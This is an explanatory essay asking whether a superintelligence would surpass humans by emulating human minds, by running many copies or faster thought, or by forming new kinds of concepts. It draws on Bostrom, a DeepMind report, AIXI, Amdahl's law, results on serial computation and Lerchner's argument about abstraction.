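# Would superintelligence outdo humans by simulating human minds or by raw parallel computation?

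## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about what would put such a system ahead of people. It might think much as humans do, only faster and in many more copies. It might rely on huge amounts of computation that resembles no human mind, or it might think in ways that humans cannot. The underlying question is whether a machine needs human-like cognition, or anything like human experience, to outperform humans.

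The answer matters for forecasts of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), gives a simple reason to expect a short takeoff. Even if engineers never improved a human-level program, running it on a processor twice as fast would make it think twice as fast, and after a few more doublings it would think far faster than humans. If faster thinking is enough for superintelligence, a forecaster mostly has to extrapolate computing power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms) at about tenfold a year. If superintelligence needs new ways of thinking, its date depends on discoveries, and Genewein and colleagues consider true paradigm shifts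 nearly impossible to predict.

AI could develop at a wide range of speeds. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay, Bostrom (2009) described an intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by AI that improves AI at an accelerating rate, and thought it might last weeks or even hours. AI might instead develop over many decades and never get far past the human level. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that a society would have to prepare very differently for the fast case than for the slow one. Economists and forecasters try to narrow the range with growth models, which require an assumption about what additional computation would achieve.

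### How far above human

Bostrom's 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to clearly beat the best individual human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the system consists of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

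Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. They define human-level AI as a system that performs at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, in their definition, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imagined experts have only 2010 technology, so they cannot build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in only one domain.

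The higher bar suits this question better. Under Bostrom's older definition, one could say that a million cooperating copies of a human-level program don't count because they are an organisation, not an intellect. Genewein and colleagues wanted to avoid that dispute over individuals and collectives, so they ask only whether the system as a whole outperforms the experts.

### Speed, numbers and quality

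*Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. For example, a software copy of a physicist that ran 5,000 times faster than the original would do nearly a century of thinking in a week. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Ten million copies of a capable chemist, dividing up the search for new drugs, might amount to one. A collective superintelligence can improve by adding members or organising them better.

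Quality superintelligence is harder to picture. It means a system that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. *Quality superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo and Leo based on the book, adds that the system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom compares the gap between such a system and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. An example would be a system as far beyond the best mathematicians as they are beyond chimpanzees, though nobody can say in much detail what it would do, because its work would be beyond human ability.

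Whether speed helps more than numbers depends on the structure of the task. In serial computation, each step needs the result of the last, so the steps must be done in order. In parallel computation, different processors, or different copies of a system, can do steps at the same time. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person running at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would do it only a little sooner than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it can do the parallel parts in turn and loses no time on communication. Groups bring a diversity of knowledge and approaches, but a single fast mind could also vary its approach from one hour to the next.

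Some arithmetic on the DeepMind bar shows why the difference between faster minds and more minds matters. Ten thousand experts, the bottom of the range, put in 100,000 person-years over a decade. To do as much work in one year, a machine could run one human-level mind 100,000 times faster than a person, or 100,000 copies at a person's speed, ignoring sleep and time spent on coordination. But the experts also had ten years to build on earlier results. If the problem contains a chain of dependent steps that took them five years, the copies would have to run at least five times faster than a person to finish it in one, however many there were.

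Hardware does not increase the speed of minds and the number of minds equally. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer would get its power from massive parallelism, not from dramatically faster processors. He warned that processor speed and the computing power a given sum buys might diverge. If they do, it is easier to buy more copies of a mind than a faster one.

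In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that speed alone was the interesting case. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something that would be "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He suggested imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed and asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. The result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

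This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to humans, because people, unlike dogs, can use writing and mathematics to store one year's insight for the next. A thousand years of fast human thought could therefore accumulate in a way that a thousand years of dog thought would not. Bostrom's position allows for both intuitions. In his view, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually build the others, so all three can indirectly achieve the same things. A speed superintelligence might spend its first subjective century designing a quality superintelligence. On that view, the disagreement is largely about which form comes first and how long the next one takes.

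### Two distinctions and four combinations

The choice between simulating human minds and raw parallel computation conflates two independent distinctions. One is whether a system works in a human-like way. The other is whether its advantage comes from more of the same kind of thinking or from a different kind. Together they give four combinations.

| | More of the same | Different in kind |
|---|---|---|
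| **Human-like** | A brain emulation running fast | An emulation with a redesigned architecture |
| **Not human-like** | A wider brute-force search | A non-human system with concepts of its own |

Bostrom described both human-like cases in a 2005 postscript. An upload, meaning a particular person's brain copied into software, would at first be functionally identical to the original, but it would think much faster on a fast computer. Bostrom counted that as weak superintelligence. Engineers might then be able to enhance the upload's architecture to make it functionally superior to human intelligence, which would be strong superintelligence. This second case is the human equivalent of Vinge's rewired dog. Nobody knows how much rewiring an emulation could undergo before it stopped being human-like.

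The purest case of brute force is exhaustive search, such as trying every possible key to a code. Bostrom cited it as an ideal job for thousands of volunteers' computers linked over the internet, since no machine has to wait for another's result. Exhaustive search works nothing like a human codebreaker, and doubling the machines doubles the keys they try without changing the method. Genewein and colleagues observe that naive brute force fails in virtually every domain of realistic size, including chess. Strong chess engines do search, but they use estimates of a position's value to skip most of the possible lines of play. Much of what people loosely call raw computation therefore contains knowledge of the problem, which comes from either programmers or training.

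A non-human system with its own concepts would differ from people in both respects, and forecasters have the least evidence about this case. Such a system might, for instance, derive from raw measurements a quantity that appears in no human theory, and use it to make predictions that no human theory makes possible.

The popular form of the question, human simulation against raw computation, compares a fast emulation with a wide search and leaves out the right-hand column. Someone can consistently reject brain emulation as a route and still expect superintelligence to be mostly a matter of quantity, or expect it to start from a human brain and still be different in kind.

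The boundaries in the table are not sharp. Bostrom described the approaches to AI as a spectrum, from "completely unnatural techniques" at one end to brain emulation at the other. Today's language models fall in between, because they don't copy the brain's mechanism but learn mostly from human writing. The line between the columns may blur too. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether more compute and better algorithms differ sharply or can substitute for each other. They also think it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than now, would be a step change, even if none were cleverer than a person.

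### What "simulating human experience" can mean

People who say that an AI simulates human experience may mean any of three things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

"Simulating human minds" may mean whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its thinking and behaviour. In the method Bostrom outlined, researchers would scan a brain in slices, use software to assemble the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections, and run the map on a powerful enough computer with models of how the basic elements operate. Sandberg (2013) stressed in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* that this would copy biological intelligence without anyone necessarily understanding it. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain.

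Simulating human minds may also mean imitating human behaviour, which requires matching the output but not the mechanism. Language models begin this way. In training, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a vast amount of human writing. In *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?*, Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang (2024) argued that this origin limits the models' intelligence. They separated quantitative intelligence, the store of knowledge and the ability to navigate and recombine it, from qualitative intelligence, the ability to reason and draw conclusions from new information. They thought a model trained on every sentence ever written would easily surpass humans in the first but remain comparable to them in the second, just as a perfect model of songbird language would have difficulty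 explaining relativity.

The argument moves from the table's row to its column by claiming that a system that learns from humans can only produce more of the same. It also assumes that training consists entirely of predicting human text, which is no longer the case. Developers now follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, whether or not a person would have done it that way. According to Genewein and colleagues, these later stages, which often use synthetic tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to match and exceed text prediction in the amount of compute they use. Self-play uses no human examples at all, because the system learns from games against itself.

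The remaining sense is felt experience, such as the feeling of pain. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require it. An emulation might or might not have it, and even a model's perfect imitation of how people talk about pain would not show whether the model feels any. AI researchers also use "experience" to mean the data a system gains by acting in a world and observing the results. A robot that practices picking up cups gains experience in this sense, whether or not it feels anything.

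A chess engine beats every human at chess. It does not emulate a brain or need to play like a person, and hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. So a machine can outperform people in a single domain without simulating human experience in any of these senses. It is an open question whether a machine could do the same across virtually all domains at once.

### What more hardware buys

Developers use computation to train a model, and they or their users can use more when the model answers, which is called test-time compute. Test-time compute can be serial, as when a model reasons at greater length before it replies, or parallel, as when it makes a hundred attempts and a checking program picks the best. Much of it now goes to agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps, use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and react to the results. A company can run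 one agent or thousands together.

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones that grow as computers improve:

- They take in and put out information quickly; a current language model can read several books in seconds.
- More compute speeds up their internal processing, through faster sequences of steps or through more steps in parallel.
- They can have far larger working memories than people, and can memorise large parts of the internet.
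- They can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while running.
- Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned, and can pause, restore or multiply them at will.
- They can share what they learn. One copy's records can serve to train the rest, and identical copies can pool the raw adjustments that training makes to their parameters.

One caveat to the last item is that a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make good ones.

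In the 2009 essay, Bostrom describes an artificial neuron operating a million times faster than a biological one, and in the 2014 book he describes digital components ten million times faster. These figures are for raw speed, not the speed of a whole mind, since a computer may need a great many operations to do the work of one neuron.

All six are advantages of quantity or convenience, and they come from being digital, whether or not the mind resembles a human one. A brain emulation would have most of them from its first day, though a much larger memory might require some redesign. The list therefore doesn't help much in choosing between the rows of the table, and it doesn't cover the right-hand column. In 2009, Bostrom suspected that the qualitative advantages, better architectures and learning algorithms, might matter even more than speed and memory, though he admitted they are harder to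 predict.

One item on the list, high bandwidth, may even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep and economical models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time. A machine with high bandwidth may never need such coarse abstractions, and so may never learn to make them, or may make very different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data does seem to give models a working grasp of human abstractions, but they think it is unclear whether that is enough.

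## What the theory of computation says

The theory of computation gives a reason to think that people could, given enough time, follow any abstractions a machine might form, even ones very different from their own. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed list of rules. Such a Turing machine can run any program that a digital computer can run. A person with a pencil, unlimited paper and enough patience can follow the same rules, and so can also run any program. According to this universality argument, humans can in principle think anything a machine can, and the two differ only in speed and memory.

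### What a person with pen and paper can compute

The argument rests on the Church–Turing thesis. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) states it as the claim that a rote worker can calculate a function with pen and paper if and only if a Turing machine can compute it. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it replaces a vague idea (a procedure that someone could follow by rote) with a precise one. Turing placed it "between a theorem and a definition". Most functions have no program that computes them, because all possible programs can be listed in order but there are too many functions to list. If the thesis is true, a rote worker can't calculate those functions either. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

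Fox argues that a machine built on exotic physics could still compute only what a Turing machine can. As far as physicists know, quantum mechanics underlies everything in the universe. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more steps. The same limit would apply even to a machine that threw its data into a black hole and decoded the radiation. Exotic physics could at most let a machine solve some problems in fewer steps, as quantum computers do when factoring large numbers. Genewein and colleagues mention a dissenting proposal by the physicist Roger Penrose that consciousness may depend on new physics that no computer can reproduce.

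Fox credits the physical version of the thesis to another physicist, David Deutsch, who later based an argument about minds on it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch called people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. If so, a superhuman AI could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers. Bostrom wrote in a note to his 2014 book that humans can solve every computable problem, very slowly, by carrying out the steps of a Turing machine. If that settles the matter, quality superintelligence is the same thing as speed superintelligence.

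A person working through a program by hand would be far slower than the words "very slowly" suggest. At one step per second, without sleep or mistakes, a program of 10^15 steps would take about 32 million years. A leading AI chip does roughly that many arithmetic operations in a second. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each fragment of a word needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a clerk working at the same rate would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. For people who have to live alongside the machine, a difference of degree this large has the same practical effect as a difference of kind. Bostrom defined quality superintelligence by what humans cannot do in practice, and the universality argument has no bearing on that.

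Carrying out a program is also different from understanding it. In a 1980 thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and never learns a word of the language. A clerk who worked through a superintelligence's program might similarly produce brilliant answers without knowing why they were right. Deutsch's claim is about understanding, so it doesn't follow from Turing's result alone. It also needs the premise that people can break every explanation into pieces small enough to grasp one at a time, and then put the pieces back together.

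Recent mathematics is consistent with that premise but doesn't confirm it. In November 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures, and computers checked the proofs. In his blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson thinks people might need years to understand the solutions. If they succeed, Deutsch can say that they only needed more time than the machine.

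Another gap in the argument is that it takes the program as given. A person could run a superintelligence's program by hand if someone supplied it, but finding the program takes most of the effort. Two equally universal minds can still differ enormously in how soon they come up with a good idea.

### Where computation alone is enough

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, worked out what a machine with no limit on its computation could achieve. They began with a measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could pose.

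An environment, in their sense, is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. It might be a maze, a card game against a fixed opponent or a simulated economy. For each environment μ, let V(μ) be the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. Let K(μ) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. The score adds up the results, with more weight on simpler environments:

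Score = sum over all computable environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe adds at most 1/1,024 of a point to the score, and one that takes 20 bits adds at most about a millionth. A program that plays only chess, even perfectly, gets few points from other environments, so the score rewards the same breadth that the definition of superintelligence requires.

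AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent with the highest possible score. It works in a cycle:

1. It considers every program that might be generating its observations, and gives each one an initial weight of 2^(−length).
2. It discards the programs whose output conflicts with what it has seen so far.
3. For each possible plan of action, it works out what reward every surviving program would pay, and averages the rewards using the weights.
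4. It takes the first action of the best plan, records what happens, and starts again.

Suppose AIXI has seen the digits 0101010101. Two programs that fit are a 20-bit program that alternates forever and a 30-bit program that prints these ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program has 2^10 times the weight of the longer one, so if these were the only two candidates, AIXI would give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next digit is 0. AIXI also needs no separate mechanism for curiosity. If an experiment is likely to reveal something that leads to more reward later, the plan that includes it already has a higher average reward.

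Nothing in AIXI resembles a human mind. It has no human concepts or examples, and the proof that it is optimal does not involve felt experience. It does need data, because without observations it has only its initial weights. Apart from this need for data, the theory supports the view that computation is enough.

However, AIXI is guaranteed to do best only on average over all computable environments, and a specialised program can beat it in any particular one. Genewein and colleagues add that this average may be the wrong thing to care about in our world. AIXI also cannot represent itself, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable.

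AIXI is uncomputable because of the halting problem. To decide whether a program fits the record, AIXI has to run it and compare the output. Some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and no general method can identify them in advance, so AIXI may never finish checking. Hutter's computable variant limits the programs to a maximum length and running time, but each decision still takes time proportional to 2^(maximum length), because the number of possible programs doubles with each added bit.

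There are about 10^30 possible programs of 100 bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters. The fastest supercomputers perform around 10^18 operations per second. Even if one of them could test each program in a single operation, it would need about 40,000 years to try them all, and real tests would take far more operations. Planning multiplies the computation again, since an agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10^30 plans of thirty steps to compare.

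*Dreams of AIXI*, a forum post, proposes on the basis of this theory that simulation is the core of intelligence and that human-like thought is one approximate way of doing it. An AIXI that observed our world would search for programs that reproduce it, and the accurate ones would contain simulated people. With unlimited computation, brute force and the simulation of human minds would therefore coincide. One commenter replied that a universe like ours cannot supply anything near the necessary computation, and also disputed that a simulated person would be conscious. The objection about computation is decisive for any machine that could be built. A real system has to predict people using far less computation than a copy of their universe would take, and a predictor of human behaviour that meets this limit need not contain a human mind.

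### The case for and against pure scaling

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for scaling in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. As Genewein and colleagues reconstruct it, learning is a search through possible models of the world, and planning is a search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, more computation allows more search and therefore more intelligence.

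Genewein and colleagues also connect AIXI to the way developers train language models. To predict its data well, a model has to exploit the data's regularities, much as AIXI favours short programs that reproduce its observations. Theorists have shown that the predictor could in principle take over most of what AIXI does. On this view, training a large model on the internet is a rough, feasible version of AIXI's first two steps, and letting the model plan and search at test time supplies the other two. Genewein and colleagues infer that developers could perhaps reach superintelligence with the current approach without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. They call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they list practical weaknesses in today's models, including in continual learning, handling very long texts and robust planning.

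The same theory shows why more computation achieves so little by itself. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as the report estimates, a brute-force search could handle programs about 3.3 bits longer each year, because each additional bit doubles the number of programs. After a decade, compute would have grown by a factor of ten billion, but the search would have gained only 33 bits, or roughly four typed characters.

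Knowledge about the problem shortens the search far more than extra computing power does. If an insight fixes 50 of the 100 bits in the earlier example, about 10^15 programs remain, and the supercomputer finishes in a thousandth of a second instead of 40,000 years. Genewein and colleagues therefore attribute breakthroughs to more efficient search, through better initial assumptions, rules of thumb, simplified models, and value estimates like those in chess engines.

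Scaling can still help, because computation is one source of the assumptions a search needs. A large model can store the results of past searches in its parameters and start the next search from there. The theory rules out a superintelligence that relies on blind search, but it leaves open whether machines will get the knowledge that narrows the search from people, from training on ever more data, or from discoveries of their own.

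How much a better method can help also depends on the problem, and AI systems settled some cases in 2026. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows takes about n^3 operations by the schoolbook method, and this kind of multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a language model. Aaronson reports that OpenAI has proved the true exponent to be exactly 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, that reduces 10^12 operations to 10^9, ignoring constant factors, which may be large enough to cancel the gain in practice. The proof also means that no intelligence can find a method with a lower exponent.

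The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, turned out to have little room for improvement. For N data points, the standard method takes a number of steps proportional to N log N, and the best possible method, in the model that OpenAI analysed, takes about N times the square root of log N. For a billion points, that reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 5.5, again ignoring constant factors. A superintelligence would have almost nothing left to discover about how many steps this task requires.

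Other problems may remain hard however much hardware or cleverness is applied to them. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as building a huge timetable that meets many constraints. Most theorists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, and Aaronson (2026) states 96% confidence in this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. If the belief is correct, extra hardware will help little with the hardest of these problems, because the number of steps needed to solve them grows faster than any fixed power of their size.

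Such beliefs can be wrong, though. Aaronson's confidence dropped from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that a standard type of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve. It rose to 96% when both companies proved that close algebraic relatives of P and NP are different, as expected.

Even a proven limit of this kind applies only to the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate methods often do well on the instances people care about, with far less computation than the worst-case bound. An airline, for example, can use a good timetable even if it isn't the best possible one. Complexity theory therefore shows that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, but it does little to settle whether such a system could design a drug or run a company better than people do.

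### How much faster many workers can finish

The count of operations so far does not show whether a machine can do them at the same time. Computing power has grown largely by adding processors, but in 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl explained why adding them helps less than one might hope.

Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time. A share s of it is serial, so that nobody can divide it, and the rest, 1 − s, splits perfectly among N workers. The serial part still takes s, while the divisible part now takes (1 − s)/N. The total time is s + (1 − s)/N, and the speedup is the old time divided by the new:

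Speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/s. If 5% of the job is serial, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times faster.

| Workers | Time taken, as a share of the original | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95% | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.10% | 19.6 |
| 10,000 | 5.01% | 19.96 |

The first hundred workers provide most of the possible speedup, and the next 9,900 raise the speedup factor by about three. Making every worker ten times faster also shortens the serial part, which raises the limit from 20 to 200. The formula overestimates the speedup from adding workers because it assumes that dividing the job and combining the results take no time.

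Another computer scientist, John Gustafson, objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If 10,000 workers spend 5% of their day on a task that can't be divided and the rest working in parallel, one worker would need about 9,500 days to do as much. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A company with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher could run thousands of projects at once, but it might not finish any one of them much sooner.

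Amdahl's formula also applies to faster minds, if N is the factor by which thinking speeds up and s is the fraction of a project's time that faster thinking cannot shorten. A biologist might spend 5% of a project waiting for cells to grow. A mind that ran a million times faster would finish the project only about 20 times sooner, unless it found a way to do without the cells. Genewein and colleagues count this among the fundamental limits on any superintelligence, because the physical world runs in real time and some experiments are too complex to simulate precisely enough.

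### Inherently sequential problems

How much of a job must be done serially can depend on the method. Adding a million numbers by keeping a running total is serial, because each total depends on the one before. Half a million workers could instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. This raises the question of which problems have no such parallel method.

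*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) defines a problem as parallel if a wide, shallow circuit can solve it. The number of components may grow as a power of the problem's size, but the depth, which is the number of steps that have to happen in order, may grow only as a power of the logarithm of the size. For a million inputs the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a parallel method might take 20 steps, or 20^2 = 400, where a serial one takes a million. Problems that no such circuit can solve are inherently serial.

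Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others, so the solver has to follow a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the stack.

Rule 110 is a clear example of a process that is easy to run but hard to shortcut. It starts with a row of black and white cells, and eight simple rules set each cell's colour in the next row from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Anyone can work out the millionth row by working out every row before it. A general way to skip ahead seems very unlikely, because mathematicians have proved that Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, and such a method would allow skipping ahead in every program that runs in polynomial time. Collisions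 between idealised billiard balls can also imitate a computer, so a general method for predicting moving bodies precisely faces the same obstacle.

All of this depends on the belief that some problems in P are inherently serial, which Liu and colleagues openly adopt but do not prove. Theorists widely share this belief, and many failed attempts to parallelise problems like Rule 110 support it. But theorists can prove very little about what circuits cannot do. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first bound of its kind to grow faster than the size of the input came only in November 2026, as a by-product of OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication. The bound is for checking whether all the items in a list are different, and it exceeds the length of the list by a factor of at most a power of a logarithm. Proving that some problem in P needs a long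 chain of steps would require a much stronger result.

Liu and colleagues go further and hypothesise that making a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions are, in general, inherently serial. The evidence for this is thinner. They acknowledge that a parallel method can handle most of the instances that come up even when a problem is serial in the worst case, and that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough. A weather forecaster, for example, doesn't need the position of every molecule. Many mathematical questions may also have short solutions that a thousand copies of a system could look for separately.

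### Why reasoning step by step helps

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, owe much of their success to parallel hardware. A transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer processes all the words at once. This makes training fast on chips that do thousands of calculations side by side. This design also limits how many steps can depend on one another. A model with 100 layers performs about 100 stages of processing in order, whether a question requires ten dependent steps or 10,000.

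The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023. They showed that, under realistic limits on numerical precision, a single pass through a transformer can do no more than a circuit of constant depth, which doesn't get deeper as the problem grows. Such circuits are much weaker than those allowed for parallel problems in general, which may deepen slowly. Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving inherently serial problems in general. But the proof assumes that a problem is inherently serial, which is believed but not proven for problems such as Rule 110.

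For some problems, a shallow network can match a deep one only if it is exponentially wider, with exponentially more parameters to store and train. Liu and colleagues suspect that models often fail on cases unlike their training data partly because the general solution would take more steps than the network has, so the models learn shallow rules that fit the familiar examples instead.

A language model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps. After each pass, it adds a fragment of text to its input, and the next pass can use that text as Turing's clerk uses notes on paper. To predict Rule 110, the model can write out the second row, then the third, and so on. Computing each new cell requires only the eight rules and the row above, so a single pass can easily do it. Writing a thousand fragments takes a thousand passes in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that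 a transformer allowed a polynomial number of such steps can solve every problem in P, including any that are inherently serial.

Repetition helps only if each round can advance the computation. Liu and colleagues proved that a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in successive rounds, stays within the constant-depth class if it is built on a constant-depth network, however many rounds it runs.

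Keeping a record can also spare a system a long calculation. Liu and colleagues give the example of predicting a video in which a ball rolls behind a wall. A model that tracks the hidden ball only has to update its position by one step per frame, while a model that loses track has to recompute every collision since the ball was last visible.

Adding chips can't easily speed up a long chain of reasoning, because the model must compute each fragment before it can start the next. At 100 fragments per second, a chain of a million takes nearly three hours. A thousand copies of the model could produce a thousand chains in that time, but they couldn't finish one chain in ten seconds. Liu and colleagues therefore urge hardware designers to make processors faster at sequential work and reduce delays in moving data, rather than only adding more processors in parallel.

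Serial problems limit what a developer gains by adding copies, but machines can still outdo humans on them. A person working through Rule 110 by hand has to follow the same chain of steps and takes at least a second on each, while a single ordinary processor can do hundreds of millions of steps per second.

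## Whether forming new concepts requires experience

A processor can run through Rule 110 quickly because someone has already defined the cells, colours and rules. Scientists who face an unexplained phenomenon start without such definitions. To explain why the planets move as they do, for example, physicists needed the concepts of force and mass, which nobody can observe directly in the night sky. Some researchers think that machines cannot form such concepts without experience, but they disagree about whether it has to be felt experience or whether data gained by acting in a world is enough.

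### Why computation might depend on a mind

The case for felt experience comes from Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no program could be conscious, however large or complex, because computation itself depends on a conscious agent. The argument has five steps:

1. At the scale of brains and chips, physical processes are continuous. A voltage can take any value in a range, and nothing in the physics labels some values "0" and others "1".
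2. A process therefore counts as a computation only if someone divides its states into a finite set of symbols. Lerchner calls this alphabetization, and calls the agent who does it the mapmaker.
3. The mapmaker must already have concepts for the symbols to stand for.
4. Concepts come from felt experience. A person forms the concept of red by seeing many red things and isolating what those experiences have in common. A program that sorts images by colour finds only a statistical cluster.
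5. Consciousness therefore comes before concepts, and concepts come before computation. A program cannot produce the conscious agent that it presupposes.

To illustrate the second step, Lerchner imagines a device that runs through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on the key used to translate voltages into symbols, the sequence can be read as a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices. The laws of physics determine the voltages but not which of these readings applies. A transistor may settle at five volts by itself, but people impose the convention that a range of slightly different voltages counts as the same symbol.

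Lerchner also distinguishes simulating a process from producing it. A chip that simulates photosynthesis perfectly makes no glucose. Similarly, Lerchner argues, a program could reproduce everything a person in pain does without any pain occurring, since each logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the symbols mean. On this view, an artificial system might be conscious, but because of its physical makeup rather than its software.

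### The abstraction barrier

Lerchner also co-wrote the DeepMind report on superintelligence. In it, Genewein and colleagues turn the argument about consciousness into a hypothesis about capability, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mostly from material in which people have already translated the world into concepts. The models absorb and recombine these concepts very well, but they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. If so, they could surpass people only through speed and memory, though many copies together might still amount to a collective superintelligence.

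A thought experiment supports the hypothesis. Developers train a modern model on as much text as they use today, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They also suggest that AI's rapid progress on benchmarks may reflect mastery of what people have already defined and can check, in which case models might surpass human reasoning more slowly than they caught up with it.

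No human would pass this test either. A scholar in 1650 with unlimited time in a library could not have arrived at quantum mechanics, because nobody had yet made the observations that led to it, such as precise measurements of the light from hot objects. Developing the theory took thousands of people, new instruments and more than two centuries. The thought experiment is therefore good evidence that old text contains too little data, but not that forming new concepts requires a subject that feels.

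Lerchner's argument leads to the abstraction barrier only with the added premise that a system must feel a concept to do what the concept lets people do. Several of Lerchner's concessions count against that premise. Lerchner concedes that AI simulates the rules for recombining concepts "flawlessly", that programmers can make symbols track concepts perfectly, and that a robot with sensors does connect its symbols to things in the world. Lerchner even expects highly capable general AI, as a "non-sentient tool".

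A simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose, but a simulation of an accountant adding up a tax bill does produce the total. Similarly, a proof can be valid even if the program that found it felt nothing. Forming a scientific concept seems closer to adding up the bill than to making glucose, at least in its usefulness. Suppose a program groups patients in a way no doctor has thought of, and the grouping predicts who will respond to a drug. In Lerchner's terms, the program has found only a statistical cluster, but doctors could still use it, name it and write papers about it.

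Genewein and colleagues themselves propose a remedy that doesn't involve feeling, suggesting that future systems may have to form abstractions directly from raw sensor data and refine them by interacting with the physical world. According to Lerchner, adding sensors and motors would not make a machine conscious, just as connecting a weather model to live instruments does not turn it into the atmosphere. But live data still improves the model's forecasts. If sensors and interaction would similarly let a machine form new concepts without making it conscious, the barrier has nothing to do with consciousness.

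### Functionalist objections

Functionalists hold that something is a thought or a pain because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. They reject both Lerchner's conclusion about consciousness and the extension to capability.

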